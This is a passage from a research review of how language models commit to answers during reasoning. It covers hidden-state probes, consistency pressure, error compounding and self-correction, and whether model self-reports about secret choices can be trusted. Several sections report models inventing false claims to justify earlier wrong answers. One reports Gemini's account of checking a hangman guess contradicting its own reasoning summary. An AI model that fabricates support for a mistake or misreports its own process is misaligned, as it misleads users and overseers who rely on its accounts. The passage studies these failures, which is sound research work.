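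Whether the probes find a confident answer near the start seems to depend on whether the model can get the answer without writing anything, not on how often it succeeds in the end. "Difficulty" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what separates these tasks. Qwen3.5-4B solved nearly all the synthetic deduction problems, and Qwen3-32B solved nine in ten zebra puzzles, yet the probes found no confident answers near the start in either case. A three-person island puzzle might be easy for a current model and still have no readable answer until the model reaches the contradiction.

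The late readings are harder to interpret. Once a model has counted the last digit in the parity task, it has all the information it needs to work out the answer, but it is also about to write that answer. The jump from 0.51 to 0.97 could reflect either or both. Han and colleagues' method would separate them only if the model named the wrong answer in between, which is unlikely in a simple count.

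The method is also biased towards the next name. Just before a model writes "Ben", the hidden state is bound to contain a lot about Ben, so a weak signal for Ana would be hardest to find there. The low accuracy halfway through the reasoning is better evidence that the final answer was absent from the hidden states examined, because most of those positions don't come just before a name.

The remaining disagreement is about words like "knows" and "belief". Boppana and colleagues describe an early readable answer as one that the model has committed to internally. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* warns that a readable answer might not be the one the model would currently give, and that the model might change it later. The forced answers on MMLU-Redux partly address the first objection, since the model often gave the readable answer when stopped.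 The Python example shows that a later change is possible.

### From a readable answer to a decision

We would want to run three tests before calling a readable answer a decision. We can force the model to answer now to see whether it gives that answer, restart it to see whether it keeps the answer as the reasoning continues, and steer it to see whether the hidden state causes the answer.

Forced answering can't replace the last of these tests. *Drop the Act* (2026) points out that the method detects when a correct answer can be extracted, but not whether the written reasoning caused it. The answer might have come from the previous sentence, or from a separate calculation that happened to finish at the same time.

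Researchers can also test whether the model itself can use a hidden state. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied single states from a chain of thought into a run that had to answer directly. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right answer for 17% of the states on average, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 28%. Those states contain something that the model can turn into an answer, which a trained probe cannot establish. But the model may not have relied on them in the original chain, since the experiment only tested their effect in a different prompt.

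Pushing a model's hidden states along a direction found by a probe has had mixed results. In the chat models that Cox and colleagues tested, it changed more answers than random pushes did. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used a probe that detected whether a model was carrying an error through its reasoning, but pushing along that probe's direction, at strengths from −10 to 10, changed the error rate no more than pushing in a random direction. The paper concludes that the probe detects a signal but can't be used to control it.

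Han and colleagues also tried to steer the model by pushing its hidden states at layer 20 towards a different candidate. They first tested whether this could change the answer at the point where the model writes it, which should have been the easiest case. It changed none of 400 answers. Because the method failed there, its failure in a harder case would not be informative, so they drew no conclusion from the experiment.

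They then swapped whole hidden states within a chain. In our example, this would replace the state just before "Ben" with the state from just before "Cy". The model wrote the other name in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed 0.5% of the time after a swap and 0.3% of the time without one.

This suggests that the model can name a different candidate in passing without changing its final answer. However, the 70.0% is not surprising, because a complete hidden state from just before a name would be expected to produce that name. The researchers describe the experiment as exploratory, and they hadn't decided in advance how small a change in the final answer would count as no effect. They propose a stricter test, which would use an intervention that has already passed the easy case and measure its effects on the next name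 and the final answer together.

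## How earlier words bind later ones, and how models go back on them

Suppose a model answers the island puzzle before it reasons, and its reply begins "Ana is a knave". That answer is wrong, and no choice of types for Ben and Cy can make it consistent with what the islanders said.

| Ben | Cy | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | Ben, a knight, says something false |
| Knight | Knave | Cy, a knave, says something true |
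| Knave | Knight | Ana, a knave, says something true |
| Knave | Knave | All three are knaves, and all three say something true |

In each of the first three rows only one statement fails, so the model can write an explanation with only one error. It might argue that Ben is a knight because Ana lied about him and that Cy is a knight because he told the truth about Ana, then misquote Ben as saying that Ana *or* Cy is a knave. If it quotes Ben correctly, it has to contradict itself or take back the verdict.

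### Where consistency pressure comes from

Most of the text that models learn from is coherent. A court report that calls the defendant guilty in its first sentence usually goes on to describe the evidence against him. A model trained on such text learns to give a higher probability to continuations that agree with the earlier words than to ones that contradict them. This tendency is called consistency pressure.

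The model processes its own words with the same layers and weights as the user's, and nothing in the text marks a guess such as "Ana is a knave" as unchecked. Because the model predicts from what it has already written, its errors carry over into later text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) mentions an older name for this problem, self-delusion.

Some of the influence of earlier words is only grammatical. After "Ana is a", the next word has to be a noun or something that leads to one, but "knight" and "knave" fit equally well, so grammar doesn't make either verdict more likely.

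Agreement with a stated claim is different. After "Ana is a knave, so her statement about Ben is false, and Ben is a", the model should write "knight". That follows correctly from the wrong premise that Ana is a knave, and the better a model reasons, the more reliably it will make this deduction.

A model can also repeat a pattern of errors. If six of the first ten sums on a page are wrong, the model is more likely to get the eleventh wrong too, even though that sum doesn't depend on the others. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that two models often got the last digit of an arithmetic answer wrong when they wrote the whole number themselves, but did better when they were given the correct earlier digits. The paper speculates that one reason may be that a model registers that its output is wrong and continues as if its task were to produce wrong output.

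### False claims in support of a wrong answer

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested what models write after a wrong opening. They built three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, each designed so that a wrong answer would need a false claim to support it.

| Question | Right answer | What a wrong answer has to make up |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Always yes | Factors |
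| Did any senator from this state attend this college? | Always no | A senator who fits |
| Do these 12 one-way flights connect these two cities? | Always no | A flight |

GPT-4 began its reply with yes or no in 95.67% of cases, and ChatGPT did so in 98.40%. The questions are hard to answer in a single step, and GPT-4 got only 16.6% right and ChatGPT only 39.87%.

After every wrong answer, the models wrote a justification. GPT-4 answered that 10,733 is not prime and gave its factors as 3 and 3,577, whose product is 10,731. In a new session, the researchers asked whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, and GPT-4 correctly answered no. GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false claims as false when it saw them separately, and ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own. Zhang and colleagues call such claims snowballed hallucinations, because the model makes them to support an earlier mistake rather than from a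 lack of knowledge.

The percentages support this explanation but don't prove it. The researchers didn't test whether changing the first word would change the justification. In the prime number questions, every proposed factor was wrong, so a model that tended to answer no to any question about divisibility would also seem to recognise its mistakes. GPT-4's accuracy was also far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had a strong tendency towards the wrong answer on these questions, and the test doesn't show where that tendency came from.

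Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt removed most of the errors. The models then answered every senator question correctly, and got at most 10% of the prime number questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining failures contained an incorrect claim that it could recognise as false when shown the claim separately.

In one chain of thought, ChatGPT wrote that there were three options for leaving a city, although the list contained only two flights. It then had to name three, so it made one up. A model that writes "there are two knights" too early in the island puzzle could go wrong in the same way.

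These results come from an earlier generation of models, and reasoning models no longer start by answering yes or no. Zhang and colleagues had already noticed that GPT-4 occasionally wrote that it had made a mistake and revised its answer. They suggested training models on examples that contain a wrong solution, an apology and then the right solution.

### Mistakes planted in a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured the effect of past errors by inserting them deliberately. Their task requires almost no reasoning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common words. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

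Nearly all the models tested got the first turn right almost every time. But the chance of completing a whole run without a mistake fell quickly, and even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, it was below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as well. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline wasn't just one mistake carried forward.

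Accuracy could have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the start, so length was one cause. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

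Larger models lost less accuracy as the task got longer. The biggest, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. But their accuracy also fell as the share of planted errors rose. The researchers relate this to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A model that is good at continuing the pattern in correct examples may be equally good at continuing a pattern of mistakes.

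Thinking removed the effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, so they seem to have ignored the errors rather than noticed and corrected them. Removing older turns from the text also helped models that didn't think.

Asking a model to check its earlier totals worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but made their replies so long that they reached the length limit. It hardly helped the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

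*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for this kind of process. Let q_t be the chance of failure at step t, let q_t^clean be its value when every earlier step is right, and let c measure the influence of earlier errors:

q_t ≈ q_t^clean + c · Σ_(j<t) q_j

If the clean failure rate is the same number q̄ at every step, this becomes

q_t ≈ q̄ (1 + c)^(t−1)

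With a clean failure rate of 1% and c = 0.05, the chance of failure is about 2.5% at step 20 and 11% at step 50. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and doesn't fit it to data. The formula has no term for correcting an error, and a mistake at the first step counts as much at step 50 as at step 2. Later steps may also fail more often simply because they are harder.

### Faster snowballing in larger models

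In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) looked for the same effect in long factual answers. Another language model split each answer into claims and searched the web for support. Chakrabarti then compared how often unsupported claims followed other unsupported claims with how often they followed supported ones.

The ratio rose from 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives the rates behind these ratios. The second row is approximate because it is the product of the other two.

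| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported after a supported claim | 74% | 29% |
| Unsupported after an unsupported claim | about 80% | about 50% |
| Ratio | 1.08 | 1.71 |

The larger model was more reliable in both situations, even just after a false claim, but a false claim made more difference to it than to the smaller model. Part of the rise in the ratio is arithmetic, because with a base rate of 74% the ratio can't exceed 1.35. Comparing odds, which have no such ceiling, still gives an increase, from about 1.4 to 2.4.

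Chakrabarti also reports that answers get worse from beginning to end, and that the relative decline is steeper in larger models. On one set of questions, the share of unsupported claims in Qwen3-32B's answers started at about 11% and rose by 153%, which would put it at roughly 28% by the end. The smallest model's share started at 63% and rose by 14%, to about 72%. The larger model's share also rose by more percentage points, about 17 compared with 9, but it stayed far lower throughout. The title's claim that reliability scales inversely therefore fits the decline within an answer, not the overall share of unsupported claims.

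The ratios don't prove that one false claim causes the next. Two false claims in a row may both be about a topic the model often gets wrong. Chakrabarti reduced this problem by using only answers that contained both true and false claims, but the same answer can be accurate about a person's career and wrong about their childhood.

In a further experiment, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to adjust the original model's choice of tokens after a false claim. The adjustment made a token less likely if the two models' disagreement about it was far from average. This lowered the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74%, even though the first false claim stayed in the text, so that claim hadn't made the later ones inevitable. But some of the improvement may have come from the stronger model's information.

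Both studies found that a model is more likely to make an error after earlier errors, and that making the model larger doesn't prevent this. The evidence from Sinha and colleagues is stronger because they inserted the errors themselves. Chakrabarti ran every model with thinking switched off and did not study chains of reasoning, so the faster snowballing may not apply to a reasoning model working on a puzzle. Thinking removed self-conditioning in the running-total task, at least.

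### Do errors compound?

An earlier section mentioned the argument that a small chance of error at each token dooms long texts. LeCun (2024), one of the best-known critics of language models, presented it on a slide for a talk at Harvard. Let e be the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. For an answer of n tokens,

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e at 1% and 200 tokens, this gives the 13% calculated earlier. Halving the error rate only doubles the number of tokens needed to reach the same risk. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes another version of the slide, which states the assumption that errors are independent and describes the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)". *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in an interview.

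Self-conditioning shows that errors aren't independent, but it doesn't change the chance of writing a text without any errors. Until the first error, every earlier step is correct, so only the clean error rate matters. Self-conditioning affects what happens after the first error, which the formula leaves out because it treats one error as final.

Dropping this assumption changes the result a lot. Suppose a chain of thought that is on track has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, and one that is off track has a 5% chance of returning. The share of chains on track eventually settles at five sixths, where as many return at each step as go off. The chance of being right after 200 steps is then 83% instead of 13%, and it stays there as the text gets longer. If self-conditioning lowered the chance of returning from 5% to 1%, the chance of being right would be about 50%. These numbers are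 invented, but they show that the rate of recovery can matter as much as the rate of error.

Miranda (2026) draws the same distinction in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. The algebra is right, but it still needs to be tested whether errors in real systems are independent and impossible to recover from, especially when a program checks the output.

Whether a model can recover from a wrong token in a logic puzzle depends on what it is allowed to write. LeCun's e counts only tokens that make a correct answer impossible. If the reply must be a single word, a wrong first token does this. In a chain of thought, hardly any token does, because the model can always add "No, that's wrong" and continue, though the probability that it will do so may be low.

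Another reply to LeCun is that few tokens matter. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, separate k key tokens, which depend on distant parts of the text, from the rest, which are easy to predict from nearby words:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Arbuzov and colleagues cite evidence that about 5–10% of tokens are key, and argue that a wrong key token is followed by fluent text that agrees with it. The "Mia" in the earlier section's question about an actress fits this description. But having few key tokens isn't enough to avoid exponential decline. If 9% of tokens are key however long the text is, then the number of key tokens, k, grows in proportion to the total, n, and the probability of a correct answer still falls exponentially, only more slowly. The argument holds only if k grows more slowly than n, which they propose as a hypothesis. They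 acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates on the same benchmark.

In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) proves an exponential decline, assuming that later tokens never undo an earlier error. He also proves that a checker that finds and repairs errors during writing can slow the decline. Such a checker is most realistic when each part of the text depends mainly on what is near it, as in computer code. A finished solution to an island puzzle is similarly easy to check, because each verdict only has to match one statement. A model that writes out this check can catch a wrong solution if it reads the statements correctly and acts on the result.

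The formula can also be read more optimistically. If p is the accuracy of one step, Sinha and colleagues calculate that the number of steps a model completes with a success rate of s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, raising p from 99% to 99.9% raises H from about 69 steps to 693. An improvement that looks small on a short test can therefore make a large difference on a long task. In the same study, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. If the formula held, that would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step. But the model reasoned before answering, so it may have made more errors than that and corrected some of them.

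### How a model changes course

A model writes a retraction as it writes any other continuation, when the tokens are probable enough. Suppose its reasoning has reached "But then Cy, a knave, would be telling the truth". Whatever comes next will conflict with either the earlier verdict on Ana or the rule that knaves lie, so consistency pressure no longer favours one side. If the model then writes "Wait", an objection becomes the natural continuation because that is what usually follows the word, and consistency pressure now favours the correction. This account follows from how next-token prediction works, but the experiments described here don't test it directly.

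Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Aha Moments*, studied such moments on knights-and-knaves puzzles and on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. They compared four models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1 with four ordinary chat models of similar size. The R1-trained models often began sentences with words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Okay", while the chat models more often used words like "First", "According" and "Determine".

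The researchers also averaged the probabilities of the words in each sentence. On the island puzzles, sentences that repeated a clue had high averages, while "Wait" and "Is that possible?" usually had lower ones. The researchers describe a low average as uncertainty, but it doesn't measure the model's confidence in its answer. A model can copy a clue from the prompt almost word for word, whereas it can express a doubt in many ways, which makes any one wording less probable.

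The averages of the R1-trained models fell as the Countdown puzzles got harder, as we would expect if the models became less certain, but rose as the island puzzles got harder. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models repeated the clues more often on the harder island puzzles, which would raise the average even if the model was no closer to a solution.

As the puzzles got harder, models got stuck more often. Some repeated the same words or line of argument until they reached the maximum length, and others began mixing languages. The researchers argue that the self-questioning style of the R1-trained models helps to prevent this. But these models differ from the others in all of their later training, so the comparison can't show that writing "Wait" helps. As earlier sections described, many such words come after the answer has stopped changing, and they are a poor guide to where it changes.

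### Ignoring, correcting or following a planted error

A model's successful corrections don't show how often it fails to correct an error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* therefore planted errors in chains of thought that had led to correct answers. The researchers altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. In mathematics problems they changed a number or an operation. In other tasks they used false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct, a reversed conclusion or a denial of a fact.

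Researchers sorted 21,238 continuations from Gemma-2-9B into three groups, according to whether the model ignored an error and carried on with the correct reasoning, corrected it openly, or followed it to a wrong answer. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Task | Accuracy without planted errors | Ignored | Corrected | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
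| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Across all three tasks, the model corrected the error in 27% of continuations and followed it in 28%. The harder the task was for the model, the more often it followed the error. This also held within MMLU, where the format is the same for every subject. The model followed the error in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in questions about global facts. When the researchers changed numbers in a difficult arithmetic task, the model followed the error in 64.5% of cases, compared with 3.9% for the same kind of change in school mathematics.

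A likely reason is that the model can get the answer to an easy problem without using the altered step. On a hard problem it depends on the written steps, so it has nothing to compare the error with. A logic puzzle that the model can't solve without writing out steps should be more like the hard problems.

The 27% is the least reliable of these figures. A language model classified each continuation as ignoring or correcting the error, and its labels depended heavily on the instructions. Across four versions of the instructions, the share of non-following cases labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%. Two people who labelled 500 continuations without seeing the original labels found that the model, using the main version, had labelled too many as corrections. In most of the disputed cases, the continuation had simply carried on with the right reasoning.

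The share of errors that the model followed is more reliable, because the two people always agreed on whether it had followed the error. However, they found that the model had ignored the error in 14 of 35 BIG-Bench Hard cases that an automatic rule had labelled as followed. In a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, the share of followed errors was 24% by the human labels, compared with 44% by the original labels. The 24% is still higher than the 15% for MMLU and 0% for school mathematics.

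The model was also more likely to follow errors planted early in the chain. It followed 33.5% of those planted a quarter of the way through and 22.5% of those planted three quarters of the way through. After a late error, fewer steps remain to build on it, and the text already contains more correct reasoning that contradicts it.

These planted errors may be easier for a model to resist than its own. The chains were all correct up to the altered step, whereas the text before a model's own mistake often makes the mistake seem reasonable. Macar and colleagues also found that handwritten sentences can have much less effect than sentences the model wrote itself.

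### What training for long reasoning changed

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also tested Llama-3.1-8B and one of the models trained on R1's output. The table shows how often each model followed the planted error.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

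The R1-trained model followed far fewer errors on the two harder sets, although its accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard without planted errors was only 20.2%. This suggests it was better at recovering from errors, not just at the tasks. But the researchers planted the errors in the steps it wrote after its thinking section. If the thinking was still in the text, the model could find the correct reasoning there, which the other two models couldn't do. The researchers also kept only replies with at least four such steps, so its results aren't fully comparable with the others.

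There is good reason to expect reasoning models to be better at correcting their own mistakes. People usually fix their mistakes before they publish, so ordinary text contains few examples of somebody making a mistake and then correcting it. The forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* describes a version of LeCun's argument in which solving this problem would take an enormous collection of model errors with human corrections. The post replies that writing one token at a time doesn't cause the problem.

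Reinforcement learning can supply such examples without human corrections. The model writes its own chains of thought, including mistakes, and the reward depends on the final answer. A chain that goes wrong and recovers gets the same reward as one without mistakes, while a chain that stays consistent with a mistake usually gets none. The training therefore makes recovery more likely where the model tends to go wrong. Sinha and colleagues give this as one possible reason why thinking removed self-conditioning. The other is that their thinking models no longer had the reasoning from earlier turns in their context.

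A model can also learn the habit by imitation, as the smaller R1 models did from text that R1 had written, with its doubts and corrections included. This is close to what Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, except that the examples came from another model.

### Why "suppose" should bind less than an answer

Solving the island puzzle requires an assumption that may turn out to be wrong. A chain of reasoning that begins "Suppose Ana is a knave" and ends "so Ana is a knight" doesn't contradict itself. In proofs and puzzle solutions, people often write "suppose" just before showing that something is impossible, so a model trained on them should give a later rejection a fairly high probability. If the model instead begins by giving "Ana is a knave" as its answer, it has to withdraw that claim to reach the right solution, and people rarely do that in ordinary text.

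This is an inference from how models learn, and none of the experiments above tests it. The improvement that Zhang and colleagues got from step-by-step reasoning doesn't show whether the inference is correct, because reasoning first also gives the model more steps to work out the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the kind of false statement made little difference within a task, but the researchers described none of the kinds as a supposition.

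A direct test would use pairs of reasoning chains for island puzzles that differ only in whether they open with "Suppose Ana is a knave" or "Ana is a knave". Researchers could restart the model many times after each opening and count how often its final answer is that Ana is a knave. If the inference is right, the second opening should produce the wrong answer more often, and the difference should be smaller in models trained for long reasoning.

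## What a model's own report of its choice shows

After solving the island puzzle, a model might write "I had already worked out that Ana was a knight". If asked how it works, it might write "I just generate one word at a time". The model writes both statements when the solution is already part of its input. The second statement is accurate, but it doesn't tell us whether the model had the answer early, since some models that generate one word at a time still prepare a rhyme in advance. The first is about an earlier hidden state, and the model could write it whether or not it is true. Such claims are easier to study in games where the model has to keep a secret.

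### Twenty questions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, consider a chat model playing twenty questions. The model has to think of an object without naming it, and the user tries to identify the object by asking yes-or-no questions. They argue that the model doesn't pick an object and keep to it, as a person would. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and if the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user then regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. They argue that this couldn't happen if the model had thought of an object at the start.

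They describe the objects that still fit as existing "in superposition", meaning that each has some probability and every answer removes some of them. Suppose that dog, eagle, oak and kettle are equally likely. A player who picks an object first will answer yes to "Is it alive?" in three games out of four. A player who hasn't picked can answer yes with probability 3/4 and, after a yes, keep dog, eagle and oak. As with the two writers in an earlier section, nobody can tell these players apart by their answers. But if we return to the end of the same game many times and ask for the object each time, the player who picked will always name the same one, while the other will name each of the three about a third of the time.

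Shanahan and colleagues use the game as an analogy for the characters a chat model can play. They take no position on whether the model represents the remaining objects at all. They point out that a model could easily keep to one object by recording it in a hidden monologue, or in code in the visible conversation.

Regenerating the reply gives the most convincing evidence when the answers vary widely. If a model names "dog" 95 times in 100, its hidden state may have strongly favoured "dog" all along, and the other answers may come from random sampling.

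### Deferred commitment

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses the term deferred commitment for the error of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed. The error can also concern reasons, because a model may compose its explanation only after the choice is in the text. The argument depends on the order of events in each step:

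token history → model state → token scores → token selection → next token

A user asks a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", and it replies "DONE". Every run that reaches this point has the same token history and therefore, apart from rounding, the same hidden states. If the user then asks for the number, and sampling gives 7 in one run and 3 in another, the runs first differed when the software drew the answer, so the model can't have already chosen 7 in the first run and 3 in the second.

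Greedy decoding would give 7 every time, but that wouldn't show that the model had computed 7 before it was asked. The model computes a new hidden state after reading "Which number did you choose?", and the 7 comes from that state. The earlier states need not have represented 7, and a different wording of the question might have produced 3.

Shkolnikov tested Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B with ten numbered options. When the prompt told the models to choose secretly, their later answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, they gave it a probability of about 99.9%. In another version, the software added an option picked by sampling to the text, and the models then favoured that option in about 99% of cases. The models could therefore keep to a secret choice once the text contained one. Their explanations also matched whichever option sampling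 had picked.

The test software wrote "DONE" and all the yes-or-no answers itself, so the model could not have made a separate choice in each run. This is less certain in ordinary games, because the model's replies can differ between runs and lead to different hidden states. Shkolnikov accepts that a model can represent a target internally, but argues that asking the model about the target later doesn't show that it did so.

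A sampled report may not even match the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. In a separate experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about an equipment log. The sampling settings often ruled out the false answer completely. When they didn't, about one in five sampled answers was false, and in some of those cases the model had given the true answer a higher probability.

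### How often models contradict themselves

*Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) includes a twenty-questions task in which the model is supposed to secretly pick one of 80 to 100 nouns and answer questions about its categories. A simulated user sometimes asks about categories that earlier answers have already ruled out, to catch the model in a contradiction. Gemini 2.0 Pro stayed consistent in 95.5% of games, Flash in 91.2% and Flash-Lite in 82.5%. A model can stay consistent by tracking which nouns still fit its answers, so a consistent game doesn't show that it ever picked one.

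*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) predicts that this kind of tracking will fail once the earlier answers impose too many constraints. For example, a model might say that its object is heavier than an elephant and later say that the same object is lighter than a cat.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, measured both the answers and the reports. One model secretly chose one of ten numbers or ten objects, and another questioned it. After each answer, the researchers made a copy of the conversation and asked there which option the model had chosen. In the table, "report changed" is how often the reported choice changed, as a percentage of turns, and "contradiction" is the percentage of games in which a language model acting as judge found one. (The paper's formula defines the second measure the other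 way round, but its discussion treats it as a rate of contradictions.)

| Model | Numbers: report changed | Numbers: contradiction | Objects: report changed | Objects: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Seed-1.6 | 17 | 43 | 11 | 0 |
| Seed-1.6, reasoning | 29 | 0 | 11 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38 | 81 | 38 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 54 | 29 | 27 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
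| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 71 | 0 | 33 | 2 |

In the number game without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reported choice changed at every turn, but the judge found no contradictions in its answers. We would expect this from a player who never picks a number but keeps track of which numbers still fit its earlier answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 often failed to keep track. Random sampling can't explain most of the changes, because the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could.

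Luo and colleagues conclude that the models' internal goals drift during the game. Shkolnikov objects that the reports show only what a model favours after reading the question, and that if the model never chose a number, it had no goal that could drift. In Shkolnikov's version of the test, the reports changed similarly when the text contained no choice, and hardly changed when it contained one.

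Even a stable report doesn't show that the model is using one choice to answer the questions. Luo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep its later reports close to its first one. The reported number then changed on 14% of turns instead of 37%, but the model still contradicted itself in every game.

### Recording the choice in private

A reasoning model can write down a secret in its reasoning before it replies, but standard chat systems discard the reasoning after each turn, so the model can lose the secret. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemini 3 had to think of a word and let the user guess its letters. The displayed summary of its reasoning gave the word as "GALAXY". When the user asked whether there was an A, the new summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and the model replied that there was no A.

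The user then asked Gemini to be completely honest, and to admit that it didn't have a word if it couldn't see one in the conversation. Gemini correctly agreed that no word was written there. It also wrote that it had checked the guess against every word that fitted, not against one specific word. But according to the summary, it had just checked the guess against "JUNGLE". The summary may be inaccurate, but the two accounts can't both be right. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made similar admissions, which the wording of the request had invited.

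For a larger test, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and made several copies of it. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word. The five words they tried all fitted the game so far and included the revealed one. The model passed if it confirmed only the word it had revealed. They also ran a version in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness. The table shows the percentage of 50 runs that each model passed when the system kept no private text, all of the reasoning, or a short private note that the model updated after each turn.

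| Model | Hangman: nothing | Hangman: reasoning | Hangman: note | Illness: nothing | Illness: reasoning | Illness: note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 76 | 2 | 66 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 98 | 26 | 54 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 92 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 100 | 14 | 82 | 56 |

A model reports its secret much more reliably when it has a written record, because it can read the secret instead of making one up. But a record isn't always enough. Qwen3 32B often revealed its secret illness in the visible conversation, which counted as a failure.

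Baldelli and colleagues also give a proof that a model with no private record can't both leave more than one secret word possible and answer according to a fixed one. Suppose the visible game so far fits both "planet" and "palace", and the user guesses the letter N. The right answer is yes for "planet" and no for "palace", but a model with access only to the conversation has the same probabilities of answering yes or no in both cases.

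The proof assumes that the secret could be either word. A model that arrived at "planet" every time it read the prompt could play consistently without a record. Models do favour certain words. GPT-OSS 120B revealed "planet" most often, and GPT-OSS 20B most often revealed "python". Two runs may therefore name the same word because both tend towards it, even if neither chose it in advance.

### When the clues allow only one answer

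The clues in a logic puzzle determine the right answer, so agreement between reruns may show only that the model solves the puzzle reliably. It can work out Ana's type again each time someone asks, just as it could arrive at "planet" again on every turn.

Regenerating the report doesn't show when the model reached its answer, because once the solution is in the text, the model can copy the verdict from it. If the model writes "I had already worked out that Ana was a knight," we can check against the clues whether Ana is a knight, but a correct answer is no evidence that the model had reached it earlier.

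A puzzle with two solutions would make reruns more informative. If Ana says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "Ana is a knave", exactly one of them is a knight, but the clues don't determine which. Researchers could tell a model to choose a solution secretly and reply "DONE", then ask for its choice many times from that same point. If the answers were split between Ana and Ben, the model hadn't settled on one. If it always named Ana as the knight, it might just favour whoever speaks first. This would test whether a model can hold an answer without writing it down, but not at what point it deduces an answer from clues.

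### What would support a report

The simplest support for a model's report that it had an answer before explaining it is a record in its hidden reasoning. If that reasoning contains "Ana is a knight", the model had the answer before it began the visible explanation. But it may still have worked out the answer while writing the hidden reasoning.

To support a model's report that it had the answer before writing anything, we need evidence from its hidden states before the first output token. Shkolnikov cites probing and steering studies as the kind of evidence that can distinguish an internal representation from a later report.

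Even if such tests found an early verdict, the model's report of it might be right by luck. To test whether the report depends on the early state, researchers could add a vector representing a verdict to the hidden states at the end of the puzzle in only some runs, keep the written solution the same in all of them, and ask the model each time whether it had an answer before writing the solution. If it answered yes more often in the runs with the added verdict, and adding random vectors had no such effect, the report would carry some information about the hidden state.

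Researchers could ask a second model, which sees only the conversation, the same question about the first. If its guesses were as accurate as the first model's report, the report would add nothing to what we could learn from the text. Researchers would also need to word the question neutrally, since asking a model to "admit" something can lead it to do so.
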